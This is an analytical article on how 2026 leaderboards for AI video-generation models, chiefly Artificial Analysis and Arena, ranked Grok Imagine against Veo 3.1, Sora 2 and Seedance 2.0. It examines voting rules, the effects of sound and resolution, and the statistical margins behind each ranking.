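Besides sound, the two rankings may have differed in their voters and prompts. If the October rules for image-to-video also applied to text-to-video in June, the scores for silent clips from older models such as Sora 2 Pro included public votes, while the scores for clips with sound came entirely from private evaluators. By December, Artificial Analysis had separate prompt sets for the two rankings, and it wrote the set for clips with sound to call for dialogue, effects and music.

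Resolution is another possible cause, because Grok Imagine can't exceed 720p. In October Artificial Analysis announced that 1080p videos were coming to its silent image-to-video ranking, which implies that voters there had been watching videos at a lower resolution. If the same was true of the silent text-to-video ranking, Grok Imagine's limit would have mattered less there than in the ranking with sound. But resolution can't explain why Seedance 2.0, which also ran at 720p and shared first place in the ranking with sound, gained the most on Grok Imagine of the seven rivals.

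Sound is the most likely main cause of the change, but these tables can't show how much it contributed. To measure that, Artificial Analysis would have to show the same clips to the same evaluators with the sound on and off.

### Image-to-video with and without sound

Grok Imagine stayed first in the silent ranking longer for image-to-video. Basenor's *Grok Imagine Takes Gold* (2026), a post on the vendor's blog, still had it first in late March with a score of 1,329. By August it was fifth in the silent ranking with almost the same score, 1,325, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The models above it included xAI's successor, Grok Imagine 1.5.

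With sound, Grok Imagine ranked 11th, as it had in text-to-video in June. Its score of 1,076 ± 6, from 15,188 votes, placed it between Veo 3.1 (1,084 ± 7) and Veo 3.1 Fast (1,073 ± 6). Both gaps are within the margin of error, which is about 9 points for Veo 3.1 and 8 for Veo 3.1 Fast. The table did not include any version of Sora 2. Neither version of Veo 3.1 was in the top five of the silent ranking, so Google's models again did better against Grok Imagine with sound than without.

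Voters who judged only the picture hardly distinguished version 1.0 from its successor, version 1.5, which led by 3 points, 1,328 to 1,325. When voters could also hear the clips, they clearly preferred version 1.5, which led by 35 points, far more than the margin of 10. Better sound is the obvious explanation, although xAI may also have improved the resolution, which would show less in the silent ranking because it used smaller pictures.

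### The rules as of December 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its voting rules during the year. The dates of some changes are approximate because they come from pages that described the rules at a particular time.

| Date in 2026 | What Artificial Analysis' pages described |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Visitors choose between two videos for prompts that the site supplies |
| 24 February | Text-to-video has a separate table for clips with sound |
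| June to August | Scores come from the blind votes of users |
| October | Private evaluators supply every vote on image-to-video clips with sound; silent image-to-video scores keep public votes from before 2026 |
| 3 December | Public votes count towards no video ranking |

The description of the voters therefore changed between August and October, and the last of the old public votes stopped counting between October and early December. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* also attributed the scores to private evaluators. Visitors can still vote on the site, but their choices no longer affect the scores.

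Artificial Analysis's December rules cover six rankings: text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, each with and without sound. Each ranking is scored separately, and evaluators never compare a silent clip with one that has sound. In both text-to-video and image-to-video, Artificial Analysis uses 1,000 prompts for clips with sound and 500 for silent ones.

Artificial Analysis labels each prompt with one of ten uses, such as advertising or animation, and one of ten abilities, such as physics or camera control. The text-to-video rankings sample evenly across the combinations. Two of the abilities, matching sound to the picture and speaking with accurate lip movements, directly involve sound, so about a fifth of the comparisons with sound test it on purpose. A person reviews every prompt before use. Artificial Analysis also retires prompts on which the models no longer differ, which tends to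 widen the gaps between scores, so the lead on this leaderboard may be larger than a user would notice with simpler requests.

Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators before they vote. About one in five text-to-video comparisons is a test whose answer people strongly agree on. If an evaluator fails these tests, Artificial Analysis discards all the votes from that session. The test votes never count towards the scores. Evaluators can choose only after each video has played for at least 8 seconds, and Artificial Analysis asks them to wear headphones for clips with sound. They also see short hints about the qualities the prompt is meant to test. These measures should produce more careful votes than an open website would, but the hints make the evaluators less like ordinary viewers, who decide for themselves what matters in a clip.

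The clips last 10 seconds, or the model's maximum length if that is shorter. Artificial Analysis shows them at up to 1080p and never enlarges smaller videos, so clips from a 720p model like Grok Imagine have fewer pixels than those from a 1080p rival. It also adjusts all soundtracks to a similar loudness so that a model can't win by being louder.

The new version of the text-to-video rankings, in use by October, also changed how intervals are calculated. Each interval includes the uncertainty in every other model's score. The earlier intervals apparently did not, since Grok Imagine's ±10 in February is almost exactly what its 4,454 votes would give if its opponents' scores were known for certain.

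In October the image-to-video ranking with sound no longer included Grok Imagine 1.0. Version 1.5 was ninth at 1,067 ± 17, clearly ahead of Veo 3.1 at 1,028 ± 17. The only published scores for version 1.0 with sound predate the October rules.

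## First place in image-to-video on Arena, February 2026

Grok Imagine's 720p version also led Arena's image-to-video ranking on 10 February 2026, with 1,402 points against 1,401 for Veo 3.1 at 1080p. That is a statistical tie, and Arena's list included no version of Sora 2. The result still adds to those from Artificial Analysis because Arena's users supplied their own pictures and prompts and could hear the clips.

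### How a video battle works

Arena calls each paired comparison a battle, and its help pages described the procedure in late March (Arena, 2026). A user logs in, uploads a picture and writes a prompt, and Arena gives both to two models chosen at random. The clips can take up to ten minutes to arrive. The user must watch both before voting, and Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. Users can't request a particular model, so a fan of xAI or Google can't keep voting on that company's clips.

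At the time, each user could start only two generations in 24 hours. If the same limit applied in February and all the votes came from the website, the roughly 124,000 votes that Arena added between 10 February and 6 March would have required at least 2,600 voters a day.

The voter also knows what the clip was supposed to look like. Someone who uploads a photograph of their own dog will notice if its markings change halfway through, which an evaluator working from a company's prompt set might miss. But Arena has less control over the task. Users can't specify which frame their picture should become, while Artificial Analysis uses it as the first frame. Arena's clips usually last 5 to 8 seconds, so Grok Imagine's ability to make 15-second clips gave it no advantage.

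Sound strongly affected this vote. Arena warns users that some models produce silent clips, so a battle can match a clip with sound against one without. In February, Google's older Veo 3 scored 1,331 with sound and 1,254 without. That 77-point gap, with a margin of error of about 15 points, implies that voters would prefer the version with sound 61% of the time. The gap for Veo 3 Fast was 66 points.

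Grok Imagine and all the Veo 3.1 entries generate sound, so neither company should have benefited from facing a silent rival at the top of the list. Artificial Analysis' later image-to-video table for clips with sound also placed Grok Imagine and the standard Veo 3.1 within the margin of error of each other. On both sites, then, the models were about level when voters could hear them.

### Whose votes the February ranking contained

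When Arena opened its video leaderboards in August 2025, people made clips and voted on them in its Discord server. Members could also vote on clips that others had requested. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes on a pair and counted only the votes cast before that, so each pair could add at most two votes to the ranking. The overall leaderboard used all of these votes, and a separate category used only those from the person who wrote the prompt.

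Because of that limit, double voting can't have distorted the confidence intervals much. Even if every pair had two voters who always agreed, the true intervals would be only about 1.4 times as wide as the calculated ones.

Arena then brought video battles to its website, starting with 15 models, and warned that scores might change as a broader audience brought new kinds of prompts and more languages. It began including the website's votes in the rankings on 21 January 2026. On 10 March it announced that only the person who wrote a prompt could vote on the result. It dropped the separate category for votes by prompt writers because every new vote would belong there.

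The 10 February ranking came between those two changes. It included votes from people who wrote the prompts, both on the website and in Discord, and votes from Discord members on other people's clips. On 9 January, when LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2026) still sent visitors to Discord to vote, the ranking had 246,130 votes, about 62 percent of the 396,333 it had on 10 February. The share is approximate because Arena changed its filters on 13 January and started removing duplicate votes from the video leaderboards.

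Grok Imagine's votes probably came mostly from the website. The 21 January edition of LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2026) had 269,915 votes, so Arena had added about 2,000 a day since 9 January. Over the next 20 days it added about 6,300 a day. If voting on Discord didn't speed up, at least two-thirds of the later votes came from the website.

The change of voters doesn't seem to have decided the ranking. The seven models that led on 9 January were still in the same relative order on 10 February, though new models had entered among them. Two of the seven received more than four-fifths of their votes between those dates. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro went from 1,874 votes to 47,635, and its score fell from 1,323 to 1,302, which is within the margin of error. Kling 2.6 Pro went from 5,974 votes to 38,055 and lost 8 points. Website voters apparently had much the same preferences as Discord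 members, at least for these models.

### How the versions joined the list

Arena added Grok Imagine to the image-to-video leaderboard at 480p on 28 January and at 720p on 4 February. The 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast followed on 10 February. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives scores that seem to date from between 4 and 10 February. It lists the 720p version of Grok Imagine at 1,400 and Veo 3.1 at 1,395, which matches the Veo 3.1 entry that predates the 1080p version. The new Google entry therefore reduced Grok Imagine's lead from about 5 points to 1.

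Arena published the scores on these dates, but voting had started earlier. Veo 3.1 at 1080p already had 8,979 votes on the day it joined the list. In text-to-video, an xAI model had 7,147 votes on 27 January (Arena, 2026), the day before Arena's changelog lists Grok Imagine.

In OpenEnvision Lab's copy of the February table, both Grok Imagine scores are labeled "preliminary". Arena uses this label for a model it tested anonymously before release, until the model has received enough votes after release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an anonymous test collects at least 1,000 votes, and the developer then receives the results privately. Developers may test several variants of a model this way. If a company releases the variant that scored highest, its early score may be partly due to luck and therefore too high.

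Later votes suggest that luck did not raise Grok Imagine's February score. The 720p version went from 13,668 votes on 10 February to 66,616 on 6 March, so about four-fifths of its March total was new. If the February score had been lucky, the new votes should have pulled it down, but the score rose by 2 points.

### A lead of one point

xAI and Google held the six leading entries in the two snapshots. Arena published the scores for 10 February (Arena, 2026) and 6 March (Arena, 2026). OpenEnvision Lab identifies the versions in its copy of the first table, and Salis names the leading ones around the time of the second in an article.

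| Model | Score, 10 February | Votes | Rank spread | Score, 6 March | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine, 720p | 1,402 ± 9 | 13,668 | 1–4 | 1,404 ± 6 | 66,616 | 1–3 |
| Veo 3.1, 1080p | 1,401 ± 12 | 8,979 | 1–5 | 1,402 ± 12 | 9,786 | 1–4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,395 ± 11 | 23,412 | 1–6 | 1,395 ± 11 | 23,406 | 1–6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,382 ± 10 | 33,565 | 2–6 | 1,380 ± 10 | 51,820 | 3–6 |
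| Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | 1,381 ± 13 | 9,408 | 1–6 | 1,383 ± 13 | 10,273 | 2–6 |
| Grok Imagine, 480p | 1,380 ± 9 | 19,547 | 3–6 | 1,381 ± 9 | 19,518 | 3–6 |

In February, Grok Imagine's lead over Veo 3.1 at 1080p had a margin of error of √(9² + 12²), or 15 points. The true gap could therefore have been anywhere from 14 points in Veo's favour to 16 in Grok Imagine's, which means Grok Imagine would win between 48 and 52 of every 100 battles against Veo. Based on these scores alone, there was about a 55 percent chance that voters really preferred Grok Imagine.

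Grok Imagine appeared in first place because Arena gives every model a unique rank by score, however small the gap, and shows ties only in the rank spread. Grok Imagine's spread of 1 to 4 meant that up to three other models could have been ahead of it. One of these was Veo 3.1 Fast at 1080p, whose confidence interval overlapped Grok Imagine's by one point. But Veo trailed by 21 points, more than the margin of error of about 16 points on the difference between their scores, so Grok Imagine was measurably ahead of it.

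By 6 March, Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 at 1080p by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The chance that it was really ahead had risen only to about 61 percent. Its rank spread narrowed to 1 to 3 because its confidence interval no longer overlapped the interval for Veo 3.1 Fast at 1080p.

Grok Imagine's 53,000 additional votes did little to settle first place, because Veo 3.1 at 1080p had gained only 807. The interval on Veo's score was still ±12, so even if Grok Imagine's score had been exact, the gap between them would have been uncertain by 12 points either way. The standard Veo 3.1 entry and the 480p version of Grok Imagine gained no votes. Arena had evidently almost stopped using the closest rivals in battles, so most of the new votes compared Grok Imagine with other models.

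The intervals are also wider than the vote totals alone would produce, probably mainly because Arena corrects for uneven pairings. The simple formula for evenly matched models would give about ±7 for Veo's 9,786 votes and about ±3 for Grok Imagine's 66,616.

The standard Veo 3.1 entry was also within the margin of error in both months, 7 points behind Grok Imagine in February and 9 in March. But Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 Fast by 20 points in February, more than the margin of error of about 13. It also led Vidu Q3 Pro, the best model from any other company, by 51.

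The result was still a large change from January. On 21 January, Google's top model led the best model from any other company, Alibaba's Wan 2.5, by 67 points. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer Google's clips in about 60 of 100 battles. Three weeks later, xAI had a model that voters liked about as much as Google's best. On 1 December, Arena (2026) gave Grok Imagine's 720p version a similar score of 1,410, but it had fallen to 15th place as newer models passed it.

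### No comparison with Sora 2

Neither Sora 2 nor Sora 2 Pro was on the list, so this first place was not a win over Sora 2. Arena added both to its text-to-video leaderboard on 14 October 2025, but its changelog has no entry adding either to image-to-video between then and the March snapshot. No OpenAI model appeared on the two January lists, the February list of 33 models, or the March list of 37.

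Sora 2 Pro's 1,368 points in text-to-video, where it ranked above Grok Imagine, can't fill the gap, because the two leaderboards have separate scales.

Because Sora 2 was not on the image-to-video leaderboard, Mink's early report that Grok Imagine was behind Veo and Sora Pro on Arena must have been about text-to-video.

### 720p against 1080p, and against 480p

Grok Imagine tied with a 1080p Veo 3.1 entry that had more than twice as many pixels per frame. Arena also listed each version of Veo 3.1 without the 1080p label, presumably at 720p, and the higher resolution made little difference to their scores. The tie therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Grok Imagine's clips were better in other ways that made up for the missing detail.

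| Higher and lower resolution of the same model | Gain, 10 February | Gain, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1: 1080p over the standard entry | +6 ± 16 | +7 ± 16 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast: 1080p over the standard entry | −1 ± 16 | +3 ± 16 |
| Grok Imagine: 720p over 480p | +22 ± 13 | +23 ± 11 |

In February, the two Veo models scored an average of 2 or 3 points higher at 1080p, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The higher resolution may help modestly, but there isn't enough evidence in these votes to establish that. Grok Imagine's lower resolution therefore probably didn't hurt its Arena score much, so the tie is weaker evidence that it has better motion or realism than the difference in resolution suggests.

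The size of the voters' screens may explain why. If two clips appear side by side on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each gets at most 960 pixels. The browser must then shrink even a 720p clip, which is 1,280 pixels wide, and most of the extra detail in a 1080p clip is lost. The difference would be easier to see on a television or in a cropped video. People making videos for those uses may have good reason to choose Veo 3.1 at 1080p despite the tie.

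Grok Imagine's 720p version led its 480p version by 22 points, which means it should win about 53 of 100 battles between them. Going from 480p to 720p and going from 720p to 1080p both multiply the number of pixels by 2.25, but the first step seems to have mattered more to voters. That would fit the screen-size explanation, since a 480p clip is 854 pixels wide and the browser would have to enlarge it slightly.

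Resolution may not account for the whole 22-point gap. The 480p version joined the leaderboard on 28 January, xAI released version 1.0 on 2 February, and the 720p version joined on 4 February. If xAI changed the model for that release, the change could account for some of the gap. The two entries also collected at least some of their votes at different times. A clean test would show voters the same clips, from the same model, at both resolutions.

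In February, Arena's voters liked Grok Imagine, even at 480p, about as much as Veo 3.1 Fast for short clips on an ordinary screen. Grok Imagine scored 1,380 and Veo 3.1 Fast 1,382, with a margin of error of about 13. At the developers' list prices, a minute of video cost $3 from Grok Imagine at 480p and $9 from Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p.

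## Behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro in text-to-video on Arena

Grok Imagine ranked fourth on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard in late January 2026 and sixth from about 10 February, though its score hardly changed. It ranked behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro both times.

| Date in 2026 | Grok Imagine's rank | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1, 1080p | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 4th | 1,357 ± 12 | 1,370 ± 14 | not listed | 1,370 ± 11 |
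| Early February | 4th | 1,362 | 1,371 | not listed | 1,369 |
| About 10 February | 6th | 1,357 ± 10 | 1,370 ± 14 | 1,392 ± 15 | 1,368 ± 10 |
| 6 March | 6th | 1,358 ± 9 | 1,371 ± 14 | 1,381 ± 16 | 1,367 ± 9 |

The first and last rows come from Arena, the second from *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* and the third from OpenEnvision Lab. The article names only two rivals above Grok Imagine. The third rival was probably Veo 3.1 Fast, which scored slightly higher than Grok Imagine both before and after.

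Grok Imagine dropped from fourth to sixth because Arena added the 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast on 10 February, and both entered above it. The drop had nothing to do with how people voted on Grok Imagine, which would still have been fourth in March without the two new entries.

### The March table

Arena's snapshot of 6 March lists the company behind each entry but not the model. The model names here come from CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026), a page that republishes the ranking with commentary. It credits the votes to a "VideoGen-Eval arena", but its scores and rounded vote totals match Arena's in every row. OpenEnvision Lab's February copy lists the same names with nearly the same numbers. All the Veo entries below produce sound.

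| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Grok Imagine's lead | Margin of error on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veo 3.1, 1080p | 1,381 ± 16 | 5,537 | −23 | ±18 |
| 2 | Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | 1,378 ± 14 | 5,743 | −20 | ±17 |
| 3 | Veo 3.1 | 1,371 ± 14 | 12,604 | −13 | ±17 |
| 4 | Sora 2 Pro | 1,367 ± 9 | 18,963 | −9 | ±13 |
| 5 | Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,366 ± 11 | 25,377 | −8 | ±14 |
| 6 | Grok Imagine, 720p | 1,358 ± 9 | 33,739 | – | – |
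| 7 | Veo 3 Fast | 1,351 ± 11 | 25,765 | +7 | ±14 |
| 8 | Wan 2.6 | 1,347 ± 17 | 6,446 | +11 | ±19 |
| 9 | Sora 2 | 1,342 ± 8 | 25,157 | +16 | ±12 |
| 10 | Veo 3 | 1,341 ± 12 | 19,331 | +17 | ±15 |

Veo 3.1 at 1080p leads Grok Imagine by 23 points, so it should win 53.3 percent of their battles. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be from just under 51 percent to about 56 percent. Sora 2 Pro's lead over Grok Imagine is 9 points, which is within the margin of error and means about 51 wins in 100. Grok Imagine leads plain Sora 2 by more than the margin of error, so saying that it either beat or lost to "Sora 2" is misleading unless the version is specified.

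Arena nevertheless gave Grok Imagine a rank spread of 1 to 10. The spread includes first place because Grok Imagine's interval, which reached up to 1,367, overlapped with the leader's, which reached down to 1,365. The 23-point gap between them exceeds the margin of 18 in the table, but the overlap test in effect compares the gap with the sum of the two ± figures, which is 25.

Testing Grok Imagine against each rival separately would place it between third and eighth. But a cautious correction for nine comparisons widens the margin of error against the leader to about 26 points, which makes first place possible again. The range of 1 to 10 is therefore conservative but not unreasonable.

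In February the same rule would have excluded first place, because the leader was 35 points ahead. The gap shrank mainly because Veo 3.1 at 1080p fell 11 points after only 342 more votes. Arena gives extra weight to rare pairings, so a few battles against newly added models could have caused much of that drop.

### Whether sound explains the disagreement

In late January, Grok Imagine was first on Artificial Analysis and fourth on Arena. The best-supported explanation is that Artificial Analysis voters probably watched silent clips, while Arena voters could hear the sound.

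If sound caused the disagreement, Grok Imagine's leads on Arena should be closer to its leads in Artificial Analysis' ranking with sound than to those in the silent ranking. Eight rivals have scores in all three rankings. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists what appear to be the silent scores, from 6 April. The scores with sound come from Artificial Analysis' table of 16 June, and the Arena scores are from 6 March.

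| Rival | Lead on Artificial Analysis, silent | Lead on Artificial Analysis, with sound | Lead on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | +14 | −16 | −13 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | +15 | −11 | −8 |
| Sora 2 Pro | +33 | +6 | −9 |
| Sora 2 | +53 | −2 | +16 |
| Wan 2.6 | +40 | +49 | +11 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | +54 | +78 | +103 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | +26 | +96 | +139 |
| PixVerse V5.6 | +1 | +131 | +130 |

Grok Imagine's lead over each rival on Arena differs from its lead in the silent ranking by an average of 56 points, and from its lead in the ranking with sound by 18. The ranking with sound is closer to Arena for every rival except Wan 2.6, and for PixVerse V5.6 the two leads are within a point of each other. Adding sound also reverses the order of Grok Imagine and both versions of Veo 3.1.

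The dates are up to three months apart, and Artificial Analysis' two rankings may have differed in more than sound. Arena's table offers a cleaner test because it lists Google's older Veo 3 both with and without sound. In March, the version with sound scored 84 points higher, and for Veo 3 Fast the gap was 100 points. At those gaps, voters should prefer the clips with sound 62 to 64 percent of the time.

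CodeSOTA puts the value of sound at 124 points, but that is the gap between Veo 3.1 at 1080p and a silent Veo 3, so it also includes the effects of a newer model and a higher resolution. Both versions of Sora 2 generate dialogue and sound effects, but CodeSOTA calls Sora 2 Pro a model without audio and attributes its fourth place to that.

Silent models also did much worse on Arena. Runway's Gen-4.5, which apparently had no sound, was 2 points behind Grok Imagine on Artificial Analysis in April and 144 behind it on Arena.

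Sound can't explain all of the difference between the rankings. Grok Imagine's leads over Kling 2.6 Pro, Wan 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 Pro still differ by 25 to 43 points between Arena and Artificial Analysis's ranking with sound, more than their margins of error. Sound doesn't explain the Sora 2 Pro results well either. In February, Grok Imagine was 15 points ahead of Sora 2 Pro on Artificial Analysis with sound and 11 points behind it on Arena, a difference of 26 points with a margin of error of about 21.

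### Prompts and voters

Arena's users write their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis supplies them. Prompts designed to test models may test different strengths from the ones visitors write. This is conjecture, because neither site has published a comparison in which the same people judged videos made from both kinds of prompt.

Some evidence suggests that who voted affected the scores. On 21 January, when website votes began to count, OpenAI's best model scored 1,356 on Arena, 23 points behind Google's. Six days later, both scored 1,370.

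Part of that change came from a shift in the scale, since old models that received almost no new votes, such as Pika 2.2 and Mochi, fell by about 6 points that week. Relative to those models, Sora 2 Pro rose by about 20 points and Sora 2 by 18, while Google's two leading models fell by 3 or 4. If the new voters had had the same tastes as earlier ones, their votes would usually have moved the Sora 2 Pro score by no more than about 9 points and the Sora 2 score by no more than about 7. Website users may therefore have liked Sora 2 better than Discord members did.

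Their prompts may also have suited it better, and we can't separate the two effects with these numbers. Arena may have changed its filters that week too, since the vote totals of several older models fell slightly. Still, the shift makes it plausible that a different audience explains some of what sound doesn't, especially for Sora 2 Pro.

A third voting site, Design Arena, ranked the models differently again. According to Magic Hour's April page, Grok Imagine led text-to-video there with 1,328 points, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1,276 and Sora 2 Pro with 1,248. Its 52-point lead over Veo 3.1 corresponds to a win rate of about 57 percent, whereas Arena's voters slightly preferred Veo. It's unclear whether Design Arena's voters heard the clips, so this result doesn't help separate the effect of sound from the effects of voters and prompts.

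### Resolution

Grok Imagine was already behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro on Arena before the 1080p Veo entries arrived, so its 720p limit doesn't explain why it missed first place.

The higher resolution may have helped Google's new entries a little. In March, Veo 3.1 scored 10 points higher at 1080p than in its standard version, and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 12 points higher. The average gain was 11 points, with a margin of error of about 14. The average gain in image-to-video that month was smaller, at about 5 points, and neither average is clearly above zero.

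Arena's records don't make clear whether Grok Imagine's earliest text-to-video scores came from 480p or 720p clips. The changelog lists the 480p version as joining the ranking on 28 January, but the February and March tables list only a 720p version. Any change of resolution made no visible difference to the score, which was 1,357 both on 27 January and in the February table. In image-to-video, by contrast, the lower resolution may have held Grok Imagine back at first.

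### Different rivals

The two sites didn't rank the same set of models. Artificial Analysis already listed Gen-4.5 in January, for example, while Arena added it only on 2 March. This can't explain why Veo 3.1 ranked above Grok Imagine on Arena but below it on Artificial Analysis, since both sites listed both models.

Ranks are a poor way to compare the sites because they don't rank all the same models. Magic Hour's April table puts Grok Imagine sixth on both Artificial Analysis and Arena, but the five models above it were different on each. On Artificial Analysis, they were Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4, PixVerse V6 and two versions of Kling 3.0, none of which was in Arena's March ranking. On Arena, they were Sora 2 Pro and four versions of Veo 3.1. Magic Hour lists Veo 3.1 13th and Sora 2 Pro 19th on Artificial Analysis.

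### Chance

In January, Grok Imagine was 13 points behind both Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro on Arena, with margins of error of about 18 and 16 points respectively, so chance alone could have produced that order. Grok Imagine led on Artificial Analysis that month, but the size of its lead is unknown, and it may also have been due to chance.

Later votes make it less likely that Sora 2 Pro led Grok Imagine by chance. Grok Imagine's total on Arena grew from 7,147 votes to 33,739 by 6 March, and its score rose by one point. In Arena's 12 May snapshot, it had 108,058 votes and a score of 1,357 ± 7, against 1,368 ± 8 for OpenAI's best entry. That 11-point gap is just above its margin of error, so Sora 2 Pro's advantage among Arena's voters was probably real. It amounted to only one or two wins above an even split in every 100 battles.

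### How reports described the mixed result

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives the fullest account. It opens by saying that Grok Imagine topped an independent ranking, and reports its fourth place on Arena later, with the scores. The article concludes that outside benchmarks show a model that "matches or exceeds leading models on quality". For text-to-video, Arena's votes are consistent with "matches", but the support for "exceeds" comes from Artificial Analysis.

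Mink led with Grok Imagine's first places and Elon Musk's claim that it was generating more images and videos than everyone else combined, which is about use rather than quality. The end of the last bullet point added that on Arena it came in "behind just Veo 3 and Sora Pro". Grok Imagine was third by company but fourth by model, behind two versions of Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. The older Veo 3 ranked below it.

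Other coverage did not clearly separate the two tasks. Aigazine declared Grok Imagine "#1 across Arena, Artificial Analysis, and Design Arena" and gave it 1,397 points against 1,395 for Veo 3.1. Those are image-to-video scores, but the article also says that the model handles both tasks, so a reader could easily conclude that it ranked first in both on Arena. In March, Salis shared an X post celebrating the image-to-video lead, by then based on more than 49,000 votes.

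CodeSOTA exaggerated the lead of Google's Veo 3.1 when it wrote that the model "dominates" text-to-video, and it called Grok Imagine's sixth place surprising. Veo 3.1 at 1080p was only 14 points ahead of Sora 2 Pro, within the 18-point margin of error, and its rank spread on Arena ran from first to sixth.

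## How the rankings changed after February 2026

Grok Imagine 1.0 lost its first-place rankings on Artificial Analysis and Arena in the spring of 2026. The exact days are unknown, but surviving snapshots and reports narrow down when each lead ended.

| Ranking | Earliest record of Grok Imagine in first place | Latest record | Earliest record of another leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound | 30 January | early February | 6 April (Seedance 2.0) |
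| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video without sound | 30 January | late March | about late April (HappyHorse-1.0) |
| Arena, image-to-video | early February | 6 March | 8 April (Seedance 2.0) |
| Design Arena, text-to-video | 6 April | 6 April | unknown |

The lead on Arena lasted at least 24 days, from the 10 February snapshot to the 6 March snapshot, and at most about nine weeks.

Grok Imagine still led on Design Arena, the third voting site, when Magic Hour collected scores on 6 April. But Magic Hour listed no Design Arena score for Seedance 2.0 or SkyReels V4, which held the top two places on Artificial Analysis that day. Grok Imagine may have kept its lead on Design Arena only because the site had not yet ranked those two models.

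ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February, within days of Grok Imagine 1.0. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* reports that on 15 February, when Seedance 2.0 was still too new to be fully represented, Chinese models held five of the top ten places in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis and six of the top nine in image-to-video.

### OpenAI closes Sora

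OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would discontinue Sora, six months after launching the app. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, and Sora used a lot of computing power. The research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, with robotics as the goal.

Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to reports cited in DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Its daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that Sora's closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

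None of these reasons concerns how Sora 2 performed in blind votes. Two weeks after the announcement, Sora 2 Pro was still within a few points of Google's best text-to-video entries on Arena.

Musk responded on social media the next day, "We are doubling down," and he promised that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic" (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026)).

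The Sora app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, but developers could use the models until 24 September. Arena therefore kept collecting votes on them, and Sora 2 Pro's total rose from 27,737 on 8 April to 33,475 on 12 May. Arena never compared Sora 2 with Grok Imagine in its image-to-video ranking, and it can't do so now because it has been unable to request new clips from OpenAI since September.

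### Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse in April

By 8 April, Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video rankings. ByteDance's paper on the model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), reproduces the top of each table. In image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,449 ± 11 and Grok Imagine was second, 29 points behind. At that gap, voters should prefer Seedance 2.0 in about 54 of 100 battles. If Grok Imagine's confidence interval was still about as wide as in March, the true figure was between 52 and 56. In February, by contrast, Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 were statistically tied.

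The text-to-video lead was much larger. Seedance 2.0 had 1,450 ± 15 points, 79 more than Veo 3.1 at 1080p, so it should win about 61 in 100 battles against Veo. Grok Imagine was no longer in the top five. By 12 May it was eighth, 100 points behind Seedance 2.0, and should win 36 in 100 battles against it.

Arena labelled both Seedance scores preliminary, but Seedance kept its text-to-video lead as its votes grew from 2,702 on 8 April to 22,185 on 12 May. Its score rose from 1,450 to 1,457 over the same period.

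Arena's voters had barely distinguished between the 720p and 1080p versions of Veo 3.1, so a 720p model had little handicap against 1080p rivals. This weakens the conclusion ByteDance draws in its paper from the wins in these tables, that motion and coherence matter more to viewers than resolution. The rank spread of 1 to 1 reflects only the uncertainty in the scores, and Arena's voters don't rate separate qualities, so the spread doesn't support ByteDance's interpretation of it as consistent performance "across evaluation dimensions".

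ByteDance rated separate qualities in its own tests, on a scale from 1 to 5. In text-to-video, its Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 for motion, against 2.73 for Veo 3.1 and 2.69 for Sora 2 Pro. For matching sound to picture, it scored 3.75, against 2.54 and 2.65 respectively. These scores are weaker evidence than Arena's votes because ByteDance was testing its own product. The text-to-video comparison also did not include Grok Imagine.

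Seedance 2.0 lost its lead in Artificial Analysis's ranking of text-to-video without sound almost immediately. It was first with 1,274 points in Magic Hour's list of 6 April. According to a copy of the table in *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), two days later HappyHorse-1.0, a model of unknown origin, was first with 1,355 ± 11 points from 5,062 votes, and Seedance 2.0 was second with 1,273 ± 8. The 82-point gap corresponds to a 62 percent win rate for HappyHorse-1.0 against Seedance 2.0.

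Yicai Global (2026) reported on 10 April that the model might come from an Alibaba team led by Zhang Di, a former vice-president of Kuaishou, which makes Kling. Alibaba confirmed the same day that it had made the model (Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026)). The model was still in a closed test, so the public could not use it yet.

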